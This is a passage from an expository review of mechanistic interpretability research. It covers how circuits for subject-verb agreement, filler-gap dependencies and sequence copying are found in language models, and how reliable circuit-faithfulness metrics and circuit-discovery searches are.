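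The choice of ablation also affected the scores. EAP's average CMD rose from 0.08 to 0.15 when it estimated the effect of replacing activations with their mean instead of a counterfactual value, and its CMD on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small rose from 0.03 to 0.29. The benchmark itself inserts counterfactual values, so the mean version estimated the effect of a different intervention from the one used in the test.

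The highest scores since then have come from a learned mask, introduced in *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026). Earlier masks need a separate training run for each circuit size. The new method picks a random size at every training step, so one run produces a ranking for all sizes, with smaller circuits nested inside larger ones. Covering the same range of sizes with older masks took about 50 times as much compute. In September 2026 the method led the MIB leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

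A CPR of 5.6 means that, averaged over sizes, the circuits favoured the right answer more than five times as strongly as the full model does. The researchers had trained the mask to maximise the logit difference, which rewards leaving out components that reduce it. The same circuits would have a CMD of at least 4.6, far worse than that of a random ranking. They are good evidence about which components push towards the right answer, but they don't reproduce the model's behaviour.

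Arora and colleagues point out two flaws in CPR. It has no upper limit, so very high values at some circuit sizes can hide failures at others, and circuits larger than a tenth of the model account for 90% of the range it averages over. They therefore added a measure called compactness, which is based on how often a circuit still prefers the right answer and gives small circuits much more weight. On this measure, their method did better than integrated gradients for some kinds of component and slightly worse for others.

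## How models track grammatical dependencies

Subject-verb agreement is the rule that gives "the key is" but "the keys are". It becomes a test of syntax when another noun, called a distractor, comes between the subject and the verb. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the distractor "cabinet" is singular, so a model that matches the verb to the last noun will choose "is". To choose "are", the model has to identify the subject from the structure of the sentence. Any number of words can separate the subject from the verb, so statistics about neighbouring words are not enough.

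Researchers score a model by whether it gives the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. A good score doesn't show how the model chose the verb form, because some shortcuts also produce the right answer. For example, a model that makes the verb singular or plural to match the first noun will correctly produce "The keys to the cabinet are". Some researchers suspected that early language models relied partly on such shortcuts, and finding out required looking inside the network.

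### Two number units in a recurrent network

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of language model that was common before transformers took over. An LSTM reads one word at a time and carries information forward in memory cells. The content $C$ of a cell changes with each word $t$ according to

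$$C_t = f_t\,C_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{C}_t$$

The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old content the cell keeps, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate $\tilde{C}_t$ it takes in. A third gate controls when the content affects the output.

The network had 1,300 units and had learned from Wikipedia text. Lakretz and colleagues set each unit to zero in turn and repeated the agreement test. Only two units, when zeroed, consistently reduced accuracy on the hard sentences to about chance. Without unit 776, accuracy on sentences like "the boys near the car greet" fell from 92% to 48%, but accuracy on sentences with singular subjects hardly changed. Removing unit 988 had the opposite effect, with accuracy on sentences like "the boy near the cars greets" falling from 87% to 54%.

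When the network reads the subject, the input gate in these units opens and the cell stores the subject's grammatical number. The input gate then stays nearly shut and the forget gate stays close to one, so the second noun can't overwrite the stored value. The output gate opens just before the verb.

Neither unit mattered when subject and verb were close together, because other units also held the subject's number. But these other units stored only the number of the last noun, while the first two kept the subject's number even when another noun came before the verb. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read the subject's number from the other units at the moment the network processed the subject. Once the network reached a second noun of the opposite number, the classifier was almost always wrong.

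The two number units still need a signal for when to store and release a value. Unit 1150, which is strongly connected to both, may provide it. According to *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), the unit's activity followed the main subject-verb dependency across various kinds of sentence. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the network processes syntax to some extent.

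### Attention heads that follow grammatical relations

A transformer has no memory cell to hold the subject's grammatical number until the verb, so its attention heads have to move that information from one position to another. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, looked for heads that connect grammatically related words in BERT, a transformer trained mainly to fill in masked words. For each of BERT's 144 heads, they treated the word that received the most attention from a given word as the head's prediction of that word's grammatical partner. They scored the predictions on newspaper text with grammatical annotations and compared them with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance.

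| Relation | Best head | Fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Subject and verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

BERT was not trained on grammatical annotations, so the high scores of some attention heads are striking. But the score for linking verbs to their subjects, which agreement depends on, is among the lower ones, and no single head covers all of grammar. Clark and colleagues also trained a small classifier on word embeddings and the attention of all the heads together. For 77% of words, it correctly found the word they depend on.

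An attention pattern doesn't show that the model uses the connection. In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, for example, more than half of all attention goes to a separator token that marks the end of a passage. Clark and colleagues calculated that slightly changing these attention weights would have very little effect on the model's loss. They suggest that heads attend to the separator when their function doesn't apply, much as induction heads attend to the start of the text when nothing matches. The pattern also doesn't show what a head writes or whether a later component reads it, because it reflects only the head's QK circuit.

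### A head that writes the subject's number

An attention pattern can also fail to show that a head is important. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) used activation patching on Gemma 2B, an open model from Google, with pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. Head 7 of layer 13 had the largest effect at the last position before the verb, although it attends broadly over the sentence. A head in layer 17 focuses on the subject noun, as one might expect of an agreement head, but its effect was smaller. A search based on attention maps could easily have ranked the layer 17 head higher.

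The broad attention makes sense if the subject's number is available in several places. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that by the middle layers, some of the words between the subject and verb also carried information from the subject.

The layer-13 head writes the subject's number along a single direction. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found the direction along which the head's outputs varied most, and it separated singular subjects from plural ones. Neurons in the MLP layers then read this direction. The most influential, neuron 2069 in layer 13, takes a positive value when the subject is plural, which raises the logits of words such as "are" and "were", and a negative value when the subject is singular, which raises those of "is" and "has".

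The model used the same head for Spanish sentences. To test whether the two languages also shared the direction, Ferrando and Costa-jussà took it from English sentences and added it to the head's output on Spanish ones. With a singular subject, the model then preferred the plural verb. When they subtracted the direction from sentences with a plural subject, it preferred the singular verb. The model's other top predictions hardly changed. The researchers found a similar head in two further Gemma models, although in one of these the intervention fully reversed the verb only for plural subjects. They tested only two languages, both European, and no models from other families.

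### A circuit that keeps changing after the model has learned

These studies examined finished models, but Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, followed subject-verb agreement through training. They used pythia-1b, which has 16 layers with eight heads each, and ten runs of the smaller pythia-410m, each with a different random seed. The main test sentences stopped before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors". A model got credit only if it chose the right verb for both the singular and plural versions of a sentence.

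At step 512 of 143,000, the models always assigned higher probability to singular verbs, so their scores were close to zero. By step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, pythia-1b scored 99% and the median for the smaller models was 97%. The scores then declined slightly, to 95% and 92%. All of pythia-1b's remaining errors involved distractors opposite in number to the subject.

The components behind this fairly stable behaviour changed a great deal. Yao and colleagues ranked the MLP neurons at the subject's position with relevance patching, the gradient method described earlier. They then estimated how many of the top neurons they needed to score at least 50% on two causal measures, necessity and sufficiency. They also scored every head by the lower of its values on these measures. In the labels below, L13 H7 means head 7 of layer 13, counting from zero. It is unrelated to the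 Gemma head with the same number.

| Training step | Neurons needed at the subject | L15 H7 | L15 H2 | L13 H7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4% | 30.7% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

The number of neurons falls steeply and then levels off, with some fluctuation. Most of the neurons stay the same. Of the 21 at step 18,000, 20 are also among the 41 at step 50,000. Eight of the ten smaller runs followed a similar course, with between 345 and 766 neurons at step 2,000 and between 6 and 58 at the end. In the other two, the neuron count jumped when the training loss spiked, and one finished with 255 neurons.

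Meanwhile, the main route for grammatical number moved from L15 H7 to L13 H7. To see whether the neurons changed route too, Yao and colleagues altered one neuron's activation and measured the effect on the verb, then repeated this while blocking the path through one of the heads. Any part of the effect that disappeared must have passed through that head. Early in training, the neurons acted mainly through L15 H7. Many then acted through both heads for a while, and by the end most acted through L13 H7.

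A takeover like this happened in six of the ten smaller runs. The new leading head was in an earlier layer in three of those runs, a later layer in two, and the same layer in one. A circuit traced at one point in training may therefore be out of date later, even if the model's answers are the same.

Yao and colleagues don't know why the circuits shrink. They suggest that a diffuse early circuit, assembled from whatever features were useful, is a scaffold for a more specialised one. They compare this with grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and much later replaces the memorised solution with a general one. The comparison is loose, because at step 2,000 the models already chose the right verb for new combinations of nouns and prepositions, which suggests they weren't only recalling memorised sentences.

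### Eighteen neurons and one head

Yao and colleagues built a small circuit for the fully trained pythia-1b that runs from the subject to the verb. At the subject's position, ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 respond strongly to plural nouns and stay close to zero for singular nouns and other words, so the model seems to treat singular as the default. Attention head L13 H7 carries the result to the last position, where eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 adjust the logits of the verb forms. Three promote the correct form and five work against it, much as negative name movers do for indirect objects. Ablating all five increased the model's preference for the correct verb by about a quarter.

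Both causal measures start from the agreement gap $G$, the average logarithm of $p(\text{right verb})/p(\text{wrong verb})$. In the intact model, $G$ is 3.48, so the right form is typically about 32 times as likely as the wrong one.

Necessity measures how much of this gap depends on the circuit. When Yao and colleagues replaced the circuit's activations with their averages, the gap fell to 0.76:

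$$\text{necessity} = \frac{3.48 - 0.76}{3.48} = 78\%$$

For sufficiency, they ran the model on one sentence but gave the circuit the activations it has when the subject's number is reversed. If the circuit carried all the information about number, the gap would fall to −3.48, as it does when the subject itself changes. It fell to −2.29:

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{3.48 - (-2.29)}{3.48 - (-3.48)} = \frac{5.77}{6.96} = 83\%$$

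With a singular subject, the model now gave the plural verb about ten times the probability of the singular one. This test is less demanding than the faithfulness test for the indirect object circuit, because the rest of the model keeps running normally. It shows that 18 neurons and one head can control the choice of verb, but not that they could make that choice on their own.

Yao and colleagues also tested the same head with every MLP neuron in the same layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many neurons as in the circuit. Necessity rose only to 83% and sufficiency to 88%. When they left the circuit alone and gave all those other neurons activations from sentences with the opposite grammatical number, the gap stayed at about 3.5.

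The head alone scores 67% and 68%. Its output at this stage has 256 dimensions, and Yao and colleagues tested whether the number uses all of them. They applied distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction $a$ of length one and swaps only the part of an activation that lies along it:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + a\,a^{\top}\left(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}\right)$$

Here $h_{\text{base}}$ is the activation on the original sentence and $h_{\text{source}}$ is the activation on the sentence with the other grammatical number. This single direction scored about 71% on both measures, slightly more than the whole head. The other 255 dimensions scored slightly below zero, so they work weakly against agreement. As in Gemma, one head carries the subject's number along one direction.

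### Where the circuit holds and where it fails

Yao and colleagues found the circuit on sentences with a prepositional phrase, then tried it on others. These are the results for different kinds of sentence:

| Sentence | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The guard near the doctors … | 78% | 83% |
| The guard that liked the doctor … | 86% | 89% |
| The guard that the doctor liked … | 76% | 80% |
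| The guard … | 67% | 78% |
| 80 sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

The results also held for subjects and verbs that the researchers had not used to find the circuit. Word frequency may not matter much either, since *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that agreement circuits found with rarer and more common nouns differ about as much as circuits found with repeated samples of nouns of the same frequency.

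One variation tests whether the model simply copies the number of the first noun. In "At the office, the guards near the doctor", the first noun is "office", but changing "guards" to "guard" moved the gap from 4.33 to −4.31, which copying the number of "office" can't explain. The circuit's sufficiency was 85%. The model could still be using a more refined shortcut, such as copying the number of the first noun that doesn't follow a preposition, though that is already close to a grammatical rule.

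The clearest failure came from adding an adverb. With "The guard near the doctors often", sufficiency fell to 42%, and the model still preferred the original verb form. The model itself handled these sentences correctly, so it must use other components for them. Yao and colleagues suspect that the eight neurons at the end work only directly after a noun phrase. This fits the other results if "noun phrase" means the whole subject, since the circuit also works on "The guard that the doctor liked", which ends in a verb.

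Results also differed for sentences without a distractor. Inserting the circuit's activations from "The guards" into longer sentences gave a sufficiency of only 53% to 59%, while inserting activations from the longer sentences into "The guards" gave 85% to 93%.

Yao and colleagues don't present the circuit as the complete mechanism. L15 H2 still carries some of the signal. L13 H7 also reads from the preposition, about half as strongly as from the subject, but the circuit leaves out the neurons at that position. It also omits the first MLP layer, which may be where the model first works out the number. Averaging that layer's output at the subject harmed the model's predictions so much that the researchers couldn't isolate its role in agreement. They picked some of the neurons by hand, pruned the set step by step, and can't rule out a smaller or better circuit. They used only English sentences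 and built this circuit for only one model.

### Agreement circuits made of learned features

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) had earlier described agreement in terms of learned features. They obtained the features with sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that approximate an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The difference between the activation and this approximation is the error term. They estimated how much each feature and error term in Pythia-70M affected the model's output on four types of agreement sentence, and kept those with large effects.

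Fewer than 100 of these parts accounted for most of the model's behaviour, whereas accounting for half of it took about 1,500 neurons. Yao and colleagues' count of 18 neurons is much lower, but the two studies counted different things and used different tests. Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for a coordinate of the residual stream or of a layer's output, and the stream has no natural axes. Yao and colleagues counted hidden units inside the MLP layers, where *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* also found small circuits. Marks and colleagues averaged out everything outside the circuit from the third layer on, which is a harder test to pass than Yao and colleagues' sufficiency test. The feature circuits also relied on uninterpreted error terms, and removing those in the residual stream severely reduced performance.

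Marks and colleagues examined by hand a circuit of 86 features and error terms to see how the model handles "The athlete that the managers like". In one of its two pathways, features detect the main subject's grammatical number and promote verbs that match it. The other pathway also starts by detecting the subject's number, but then uses features that detect phrase or clause boundaries to move that number to the end of the relative clause. The circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase overlapped heavily with this one, while those for simple sentences and for agreement inside a relative clause overlapped less. Yao and colleagues similarly got weak results when they transferred activations from simple sentences.

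This small circuit reproduced only 21% of the model's performance, so most of the mechanism lies outside it. Still, the second pathway resembles what the other two studies found. In Gemma, words between the subject and verb encode the subject's number, and in pythia-1b the main head reads the number partly from the preposition. All three models seem to pass some of this information through intermediate words.

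### The same heads in 29 languages

Languages differ in how much agreement they mark. Spanish has a different present-tense ending for almost every person, English changes the verb only after "he", "she" or "it", and Swedish doesn't change it at all. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) used this variation to study when a multilingual model reuses the same heads. They tested 29 languages in six models from the BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

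Each prompt contained an instruction, in the language being tested, to give the present tense of a verb, and ended with a pronoun and any part of the verb before its final token. Gidi and colleagues changed the pronoun, for instance from "I" to "he", and patched each head's output from one version of the prompt into the other. This gave them a map of how much each head mattered in each language. They then correlated the maps of two languages within the same model, ignoring whether a head helped or hindered.

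Among the 24 languages that mark agreement throughout, the correlation averaged 0.59 when the score measured how far a head restored the preference for one ending over the other. This average ranged from 0.50 to 0.69 depending on which grammatical persons the researchers compared. Correlations for individual pairs of languages varied widely.

This score requires two different endings, so it can't be calculated for languages without agreement. For those, Gidi and colleagues measured only how much patching raised the logit of the correct form. On this second score, languages with agreement were much more similar to one another than to languages without it. Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, which lack agreement, also had fairly little in common with one another.

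The comparison within English is the most convincing because the language and the prompt stay the same. In all six models, the English maps were more similar to those of the languages with agreement when the contrast involved a third-person singular verb, the only case where English changes the verb's ending. The overlap therefore seems to depend on whether the task requires agreement.

Gidi and colleagues also compared where the shared heads attend, and report a similarity of about 0.93 across languages. This is weaker evidence because they sorted attention into only three categories (the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else). About 70% of the attention went to "everything else", so the profiles would look fairly similar in any case.

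The prompts also contain no distractor. The pronoun comes immediately before the verb, so a model can succeed without working out which noun is the subject. The study shows that heads involved in choosing verb endings overlap across languages, but not whether heads involved in the syntactic part of the task do too. It included only prompts that the models answered correctly, and it didn't examine MLP neurons, which turned out to matter in both Gemma and pythia-1b.

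### Fillers and gaps

Besides agreement, long-distance dependencies include the link between a filler and a gap. In "I know who the man liked", the filler is "who", which is the object of "liked" but comes earlier in the sentence. The gap is the empty place after "liked", where an object would normally go. A model that tracks this dependency should predict that the sentence ends after "liked". After "I know that the man liked", it should predict an object such as "him".

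Many linguistic theories hold that questions, relative clauses and several other constructions share this mechanism. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested whether the same is true in language models. They used DAS to learn a direction in the residual stream that switches the model's expectation of a gap on or off in one construction, then applied it to other constructions, such as the one in "It was the boy that the man liked". The main results come from a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, and two larger models behaved similarly.

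The directions transferred far better among the seven constructions than to two controls. One was subject-verb agreement, and the other used pairs of verbs such as "ran" and "liked", which also determine whether a full stop or an object comes next, but without any filler. The experiment measures the gap partly through punctuation, so directions that merely promoted full stops could have transferred among the constructions, but they would have transferred to the verb control as well.

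The constructions shared their directions only in part. Transfer was stronger when both fillers were people or both were things, a distinction that plays no role in standard accounts of the grammar. Directions learned on common constructions tended to transfer to rarer ones, with exceptions such as relative clauses, which are very common but transferred poorly. A direction learned on single-clause sentences lost much of its effect in the middle of a two-clause sentence and regained some of it near the final verb.

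The method shows that one direction can control several constructions, but unlike the work on agreement, it doesn't identify the heads that move the information or the neurons that read it. Boguraev and colleagues have found evidence of a common representation for filler-gap dependencies, but they haven't yet identified a circuit.

Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, repeated the experiment on a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, trained on about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child has heard by age 12. They compared questions such as "What did the student read?" with topicalised sentences such as "This book, the student read", which are very rare in speech to children. They measured how far the intervention shifted the log-odds between the two continuations. A shift of 8, which they count as strong, multiplies the odds by about 3,000.

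The shift was close to 1 after a million tokens of training and about 3 after 10 million, and it passed 8 only after about 50 million. Children show some sensitivity to these dependencies at about 18 months, so the model needed far more language than they do. At 100 million tokens, a direction learned on questions shifted other questions by 10.6 but topicalised sentences by only 6.2. A direction learned on topicalised sentences shifted questions by 7.8. Desai and Nair had expected better transfer from questions, the more common construction. In later checkpoints of the same model, the difference in transfer had disappeared.

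## Whether a discovered circuit is the only one

Researchers write about "the indirect object circuit" and "the induction circuit" as if each behaviour had exactly one circuit. Search methods encourage this assumption because each run returns a single subgraph. Component names depend on it too. An S-inhibition head, for example, is named for its role in one particular circuit. If a second circuit produced the same behaviour without that head, or with the head in another role, the name might reflect which circuit the search found rather than a fact about the model.

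### Every circuit in a tiny network

Researchers can list every candidate circuit in a small enough network, though not in a language model. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They ran every subgraph on its own and found 85 circuits that made no errors.

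Méloux and colleagues then looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that each neuron could stand for. An interpretation counted as valid if every neuron's activations split into "true" and "false" ranges consistent with the gates before it. The 85 circuits had an average of 536 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and searching for neurons that matched the intermediate steps, so that intervening on a step had the same effect on the output as intervening on its neurons. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each version of XOR.

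Méloux and colleagues found that the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, at least up to four gates. Language models learn far more than one task, so the problem may be less severe in them than in these small networks. But the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

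### Seventy-five circuits for copying a sequence

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, by a group at the Technical University of Darmstadt, examines this question in language models. The group used a copying task that suits induction heads. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the target. The words came from one of four bands, grouped by how common they are in the training data, or from a mix of the bands as a control. The task is the same for rare and common words, so it gives no reason to expect different mechanisms.

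The researchers ran ACDC, the edge-pruning algorithm, on three fresh samples for each of the five conditions. They did this with five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges that appear in either circuit. They also tested each circuit on the other conditions, and measured how well the model performed with only the edges common to all five conditions (the strict core).

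| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions | Strict core's share of circuit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 71% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 67% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 53% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 45% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 14% |

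The circuits' structure suggests some specialisation by word frequency, but accuracies hardly changed when the researchers swapped circuits between conditions. Circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly but reliably more than those from different bands, and in the four larger models the circuits for rarer words were bigger. Most of the structural variation, however, was unrelated to frequency. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges recurred in all three extractions from the same band, although each circuit did about as well on the other samples' test data as on its own.

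Transfer between bands was asymmetric, which these averages don't show. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on the two more common ones, but circuits from the common bands scored only 72% on the rarer ones, so they aren't full substitutes. The researchers attribute the asymmetry to size, since the larger circuits contain most of the edges in the smaller ones.

The strict core shrinks in larger models, but a looser one does much better. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. To find out what the remaining edges do, the researchers added each condition's own edges to the strict core and calculated

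$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain in accuracy on the other conditions}}{\text{gain in accuracy on the edges' own condition}}$$

A value near 1 means that the edges help in every condition. In Pythia-1.4b the gains were 0.733 and 0.756, an efficiency of 97%, and the other models ranged from 81% to 96%. The researchers describe the added edges as unique to one condition. But in every model, the gain on the edges' own condition equals the whole gap between the strict core and the full circuit, and edges unique to one condition account for almost none of that gap. The test therefore probably included edges that several conditions share, which should help in other conditions too. The whole-circuit results in the table don't have this problem.

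The researchers also ran a check without using extracted circuits. They took the residual stream at the last position of one prompt and inserted it into another. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the inserted activation at least 94% of the time. This rate was almost the same whether or not the two prompts came from the same frequency band.

The heads with the best-known names in the field are among the most stable parts of these circuits. In Pythia-1.4b, all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head were in the strict core, and previous-token heads were also over-represented there. The edges that varied often involved heads that attend broadly or to the start of the text.

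### A positive control and a second task

A test that finds no difference may be too insensitive to detect one. The researchers therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, selected by the first token of the prompt. Under one rule the model had to copy from the prompt, and under the other it had to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Six models learned both rules and passed a separate ablation check, which showed that copying relied on attention heads and using the table relied on MLP layers.

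Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly between samples. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, and a circuit for one rule scored 0.58 on the other, little better than choosing at random between the two rules' answers. The method can therefore detect two mechanisms when they differ this much, but it is unknown whether it would detect subtler differences in a pretrained model.

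The group also repeated the main analyses on subject-verb agreement, using another 75 circuits. The structure of these circuits hardly depended on how common the nouns were. Transfer efficiency was 94% to 99% for the three frequency bands with nouns of matched length, and edges shared by most conditions again recovered nearly all of the accuracy. Pythia-410m was the only model whose circuits had a statistically significant advantage on their own band, and that advantage was 1.9 percentage points. Circuits for rarer nouns were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models. This fits the explanation that circuit size caused the asymmetry in copying.

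*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* covers one model family, two tasks and one kind of variation in the input. In the copying experiment, the tests could miss own-band advantages smaller than about one to three points, depending on the model. ACDC keeps or removes an edge at all token positions at once, so it could miss a difference between two bands that use the same edge at different positions. The researchers did not repeat the residual-stream swaps on the agreement task.

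### Backups and redundant routes

Redundancy may explain why a search returns different circuits for the same computation. For example, Wang and colleagues found backup name movers, which promote the right name when the main ones are missing. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated important heads, other heads contributed more, and they named this compensation the Hydra effect. Redundant parts can also work in parallel without any ablation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recounts that researchers studying step-by-step reasoning in Llama-2 7B found several pathways writing the answer to the residual stream at once.

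When either of two routes is sufficient, a tiny difference in the sample can determine which one ACDC keeps. The Darmstadt group checked this by ranking edges with EAP-IG, the gradient-based method. Where ACDC had kept N edges, those in the strict core ranked well within EAP-IG's top N, while 59% to 84% of the edges unique to one condition ranked below the top N.

The researchers do not conclude that the models contain many independent circuits for copying. Much of the same variation could come from an unstable search, or from a model with one main route and many small, interchangeable contributions. To tell these explanations apart, they would have to ablate several candidate circuits separately and together. Redundancy can also change during training, as when the leading head for agreement lost its role to another.

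### What the score leaves switched on

Whether two circuits look equally good depends on how researchers score them. Suppose a head sends its output to 100 later components, and the circuit includes three of these connections. Edge-level scoring keeps those three and replaces what the other 97 carry with activations from a corrupted prompt. Source-level scoring keeps all 100, because the head is the source of at least one edge in the circuit. The score then includes the effects of connections that the search had removed.

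In the copying experiment, source-level scoring raised the strict core's accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest, where it went from about 12% to about 97%. A fragment that can barely do the task alone therefore looked nearly complete. ACDC's full circuits had less room to improve, since they already scored 88% at the edge level in the largest model. But source-level scoring could still make two incomplete circuits look equally faithful and hide what each lacks.

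Scoring a circuit by its individual edges instead of whole heads can also raise its score. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect objects, which had originally achieved 87% of the model's logit difference. The score rose when they ablated edges instead of heads, and the median rose well above 100% when they also kept each edge only at the token positions specified in the circuit. Head-level scoring keeps extra connections that can hinder the right answer as well as help it, so edge-level scoring is the more exact test of a circuit defined by its edges.

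Miller and colleagues also found that scores fell when they ablated at every token position, and that scores were higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence than when it came second. Some prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent. A good average can therefore combine prompts on which the circuit scores far above 100 per cent with others on which it fails.

The choice of ablation can even change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues used a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program, which calculates the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One of the transformer's edges carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. So replacing that edge's activation with one from another input has no effect, but setting it to zero breaks the calculation. The edge belongs to the circuit under zero ablation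 but not under replacement, even though the program is known.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, asked how close published circuits come to an ideal one. They proposed three strict tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better on a random prompt. With the tolerance they used, the circuit should win between 40% and 60% of the time.
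- Independence: after researchers remove the circuit, the remaining model's performance on a prompt should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit, which presumably does nothing useful.

Two circuits compiled from known programs passed all three tests. An induction circuit from a small transformer passed independence and minimality but not equivalence. A circuit that completes variable names in Python documentation passed only minimality. The indirect object circuit failed every test, as did a GPT-2 small circuit that completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the indirect object circuit, and half from the circuit for years, with little effect on faithfulness.

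If a circuit fails the independence test, useful information remains outside it, which agrees with the gaps Wang and colleagues found in their completeness tests. Passing is weaker evidence, because a circuit passes the equivalence or independence test when the data show no significant departure from the ideal. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real departure.

The indirect object circuit was still significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. An imperfect circuit can therefore point to important components, even if it includes many unnecessary edges and omits some necessary ones.

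### When different prompts use different mechanisms

In the copying experiment, different circuits did the same job. Researchers can also mistake several mechanisms for one. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each indirect object sentence. They worked backwards from the output, looking for the signals that make each head attend where it does. Their method doesn't need a corrupted prompt.

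The circuits in GPT-2 small fell into two clusters, depending on whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. In Pythia-160M, the clusters were smaller and followed the prompts' wording. Name mover 9.9 took part in both GPT-2 clusters but received very different signals in each. For "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", several heads marked "Kelly" as the second item of a pair, and the name mover used that mark to find the name. When the correct name came first, this mark could not identify it, and the head instead used more general cues about sentence structure. "Name mover" therefore describes what the head writes in both cases, but not how it finds the name.

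Franco and colleagues call the descriptions of these signals suggestive because a language model wrote them. They also grouped circuits by shared signals but did not test whether a circuit from one cluster works on prompts from the other. The copying experiment showed why this test is needed.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a circuit found on one variant of a task also works on another. They made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter, and extracted a circuit for each variant in up to three models. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 had circuits that each worked on the other variant, 86 had only one that did, and seven had none. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one of them. The circuit extracted from Qwen2.5-7B for questions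 about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

All nine pairs of variants for repeated sequences transferred in both directions, which agrees with the Darmstadt results. The seven failures in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. One-way transfer is harder to interpret, because one mechanism may include the other or the two may only overlap. The criterion was also strict, counting any shortfall larger than sampling noise as a failure. By that standard, the asymmetry in Pythia-1.4b would probably count as one-way transfer too.

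A circuit can have high faithfulness and still combine two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues extracted one circuit from an equal mix of addition and box prompts in Llama-3.1-8B. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, while the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes. Nearly all the combined circuit's edges came from one or both of the circuits found for each task separately, so the search had merged two mechanisms into one subgraph.

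One proposed method groups prompts before the search by which edges matter for each prompt. This largely kept the variants apart in the seven clearest cases. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently better separated than circuits from random groups.

### What researchers can claim about a circuit

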